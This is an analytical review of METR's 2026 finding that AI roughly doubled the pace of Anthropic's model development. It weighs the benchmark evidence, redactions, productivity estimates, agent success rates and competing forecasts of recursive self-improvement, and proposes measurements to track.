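Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

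Their main benchmark measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
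| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and according to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as noise in the scores.

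METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to tasks that agents carry out, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He had not found a clear explanation of the difference. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because programming matters more for starting a feedback loop. The emphasis on programming also makes the index a poorer guide to AI progress in general.

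Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) With those models included, the data no longer fit the explanation that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. A sceptic could argue this from the public models alone. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic staff could use it, which is also the day they could start using it to help develop its successor.

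### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but not why. METR first looked for causes other than AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute but could not rule out every other cause, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that these other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It judged that by October 2026, AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

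The interviews suggested that AI helps researchers try far more experiments, including some they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

The 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate by people who had seen the data. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and no experiment compared teams that had the latest models with similar teams that did not. If the estimate is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

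Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

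According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress from speeding up again in the coming year. This is evidence against critics who expect a shortage of chips or experiments to stop the process almost immediately. However, the finding covers only a year. It is also where the redactions matter most, because they keep outsiders from seeing which bottlenecks METR considered or how close they were.

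Anthropic's own estimates were similar but differed between the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, but did not say how close to two the estimate was. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

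The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI's help is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already passed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

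### From faster engineers to a faster company

Anthropic reports much more than a doubling for individual staff, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. By May, according to BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*, Claude was responsible for more than 80 per cent of merged code and succeeded at 76 per cent of open-ended engineering tasks. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

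These figures probably overstate the gain. Anthropic says this about the eightfold rise, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it was weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, the wording could influence the answers, and previous research had shown that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

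Still, a large gain for each researcher can come with a much smaller one for the company. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's output if each line were as useful as before. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. For illustration, if output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive.

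Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the doubled pace of the company back to the individual researcher:

1. Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. Compute has not grown faster than before, so algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of it, they must now improve three times as fast, and if they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause, she uses a range of two to three.
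2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute has not sped up, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

A tenfold increase here means that researchers get ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, as if time ran faster for them. This is different from giving each researcher nine assistants.

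Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to the poll's figure of 12. But the match depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour accounts for only about a third of research spending. With that share, the second step uses a cube instead of a square, and the range becomes 8 to 27. The calculation also starts from METR's doubling, so the match supports METR's conclusion only as far as the poll is reliable.

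### Agents that do some research tasks and fail at others

A more concrete measure is how often AI agents finish a research task without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year.

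Agents with success rates like these can save less time than it seems. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours. She spends half an hour checking the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the work herself.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

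A project split evenly between the easiest and hardest kinds of task would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the researcher would spend most of her time on the hard ones. The example leaves out running many agents at once, which could increase the gain, and failures she doesn't notice, which could eliminate it.

The figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Early on, they may delegate only tasks that suit agents, which would make the success rate overstate the agents' ability. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

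METR's next publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested what agents can do when success is hard to check. It updated METR's time horizon, which had been doubling about every four months for the leading models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

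Progress remained exponential on tasks that software can check, but the models did much worse when they had to use judgement. They were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result is relevant to whether agents could take over the whole job.

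The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to close. Patel, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He argues that wherever developers can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. But only some AI research offers such practice, so AI might advance quickly in the narrow capabilities that are easy to check and leave people to do the rest.

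### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. Smith summarises his grounds for doubting an explosion:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
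- Each gain in capability brings a smaller gain in the speed of research.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against the last point, at least for Anthropic, but weaker evidence against the others. Naam had also suggested that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace, which is close to the third step of Cotra's calculation. OpenAI's November figures partly support him, because its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But the success rate had doubled in seven months, so a sceptic can't rely on it staying low.

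Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same, and he asks for better data. METR's unpublished evidence is the kind of data he needs, but because it is redacted, neither he nor his opponents can use it to check his estimate.

### Narayanan's chain and Mowshowitz's extrapolation

Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, describes the path to an intelligence explosion as a chain of steps that begins when researchers delegate tasks to AI, and he argues that no step guarantees the next. The evidence from 2026 shows why it matters to distinguish the steps. An agent may complete a task without saving the researcher much time, because someone has to check the work. Faster researchers may not speed up the company if they have to wait for experiments. And a company that has sped up may not keep accelerating, because discoveries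 get harder.

At Anthropic, the process seems to have reached the level of the whole company. Narayanan's argument is a good reason not to treat this as proof that the remaining steps will follow, but it doesn't show that any particular step is likely to fail. To show that, a critic needs evidence of a bottleneck or of strongly diminishing returns.

Mowshowitz thinks such evidence is missing. He notes that METR reported neither a clear bottleneck nor diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. By his reading, progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the results could matter less than he expects. His argument has some support from the record of well-informed forecasters, who had been too cautious.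 The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's assessment led Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, to change their forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without any AI. In August, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

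They tried several ways of extrapolating, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method kept only the model runs where AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November, and gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a contribution of 1.2 in May, the median became later, because most of the original runs had been rising more steeply. A forecast based on the level alone can therefore give too early a date. The recent rate of change matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it well. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

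### Why a doubled pace fits both

In Jones's model of research, a doubling in the speed of a company's progress could be a one-off gain, a lasting improvement or the start of runaway acceleration.

Before AI helped, growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and experimental compute, made up for the rising difficulty of discoveries, and progress stayed steady. Now suppose that AI's growing help makes up for a share S of the rising difficulty. Outside inputs grow at the same rate as before but only have to cover the rest, so progress can go faster before difficulty catches up. It settles at

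1 / (1 − S)

times the old pace. If S is 0.5, the pace settles at exactly twice the old one. If S is 0.8, it settles at five times. If S is 1 or more, the pace never settles and keeps rising.

The table compares three companies whose algorithms are all improving at twice the old pace. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year and that β, which measures how much harder each advance makes the next, is 0.5.

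| Time from today | One-off gain (S = 0) | Partial loop (S = 0.5) | Runaway (S = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2 | 30 |

In the first case, AI multiplies research effort once and then stops getting more useful. The gain fades because the company reaches the harder discoveries sooner. In the second, AI keeps helping more, but never enough to sustain progress without more people and chips. In the third, the model reaches infinity after about two years and three months, although in practice this would be prevented because each generation of AI would take some minimum time to develop.

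The formula also makes estimates of the loop's strength comparable, provided they measure roughly the same thing. Naam claims the loop needs to be five to ten times as strong, which implies that S is between 0.1 and 0.2 and that progress would settle at only 1.1 to 1.25 times the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at about 9 per cent per index point and the gain the loop needs at 15 per cent, which implies that S is about 0.6 and that progress would settle at about 2.5 times the old pace.

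So METR's finding could hold even if the feedback loop is far below the runaway threshold. But it is hard to reconcile with Naam's figure unless much of the gain is a one-time jump. If AI progress is still 1.7 times as fast a year from now, without unusual growth in staff or chips, Naam's estimate was probably too low.

S could rise over time if each new model takes over more of the research that people still do. Lifland and colleagues infer that each point on the capability index has recently added more to research speed than the one before. S could also fall if agents have already taken over the easy tasks. A partial loop today might therefore become a runaway one later, or weaken.

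### Measurements to watch

Repeating METR's assessment after six months might not be enough to distinguish the three cases, because the table's figures for that date (1.6, 2 and 3.0) all lie within the range that METR said would not surprise it. After a year, the runaway should stand out clearly, but the one-off gain and the partial loop would still be hard to tell apart. Separating those two could take several years or a more precise measure of progress.

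Better benchmarks would help. Scores on Anthropic's are increasingly close to the maximum, which could make runaway progress look like a slowdown. Longer and more open-ended tests, like those in METR's update, leave more room for scores to rise. Useful AI-designed evaluations would also be an early sign that agents were taking over work that now needs human judgement.

Evaluators cannot estimate S from the pace alone, because extra hiring or chips could also raise the pace. They also need figures for staff, experimental compute and algorithmic progress over the same period. If a company kept up a doubled pace while its workforce and computing power grew more slowly than before, its loop must be stronger than the formula suggests. If the pace fell back as soon as hiring slowed, people would still be doing more of the work than the 80 per cent estimate implies.

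It would also help to know whether each new model adds more to research speed than the last. Polls can't settle this, but a company could withhold its newest model from some randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their results with those of the other teams. The dates when staff first get each internal model would show whether the time between generations is shrinking. Companies already have most of this information, and METR saw some of it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

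Deliberate slowdowns could distort all these measurements. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September, while METR's assessment was under way, Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. If Anthropic follows that advice, its progress could fall back towards the old pace in 2027 even if the feedback loop is strong enough to cause runaway growth. Evaluators would therefore have to record when a company paused or held back a model, and ask how quickly its research was moving at the time.
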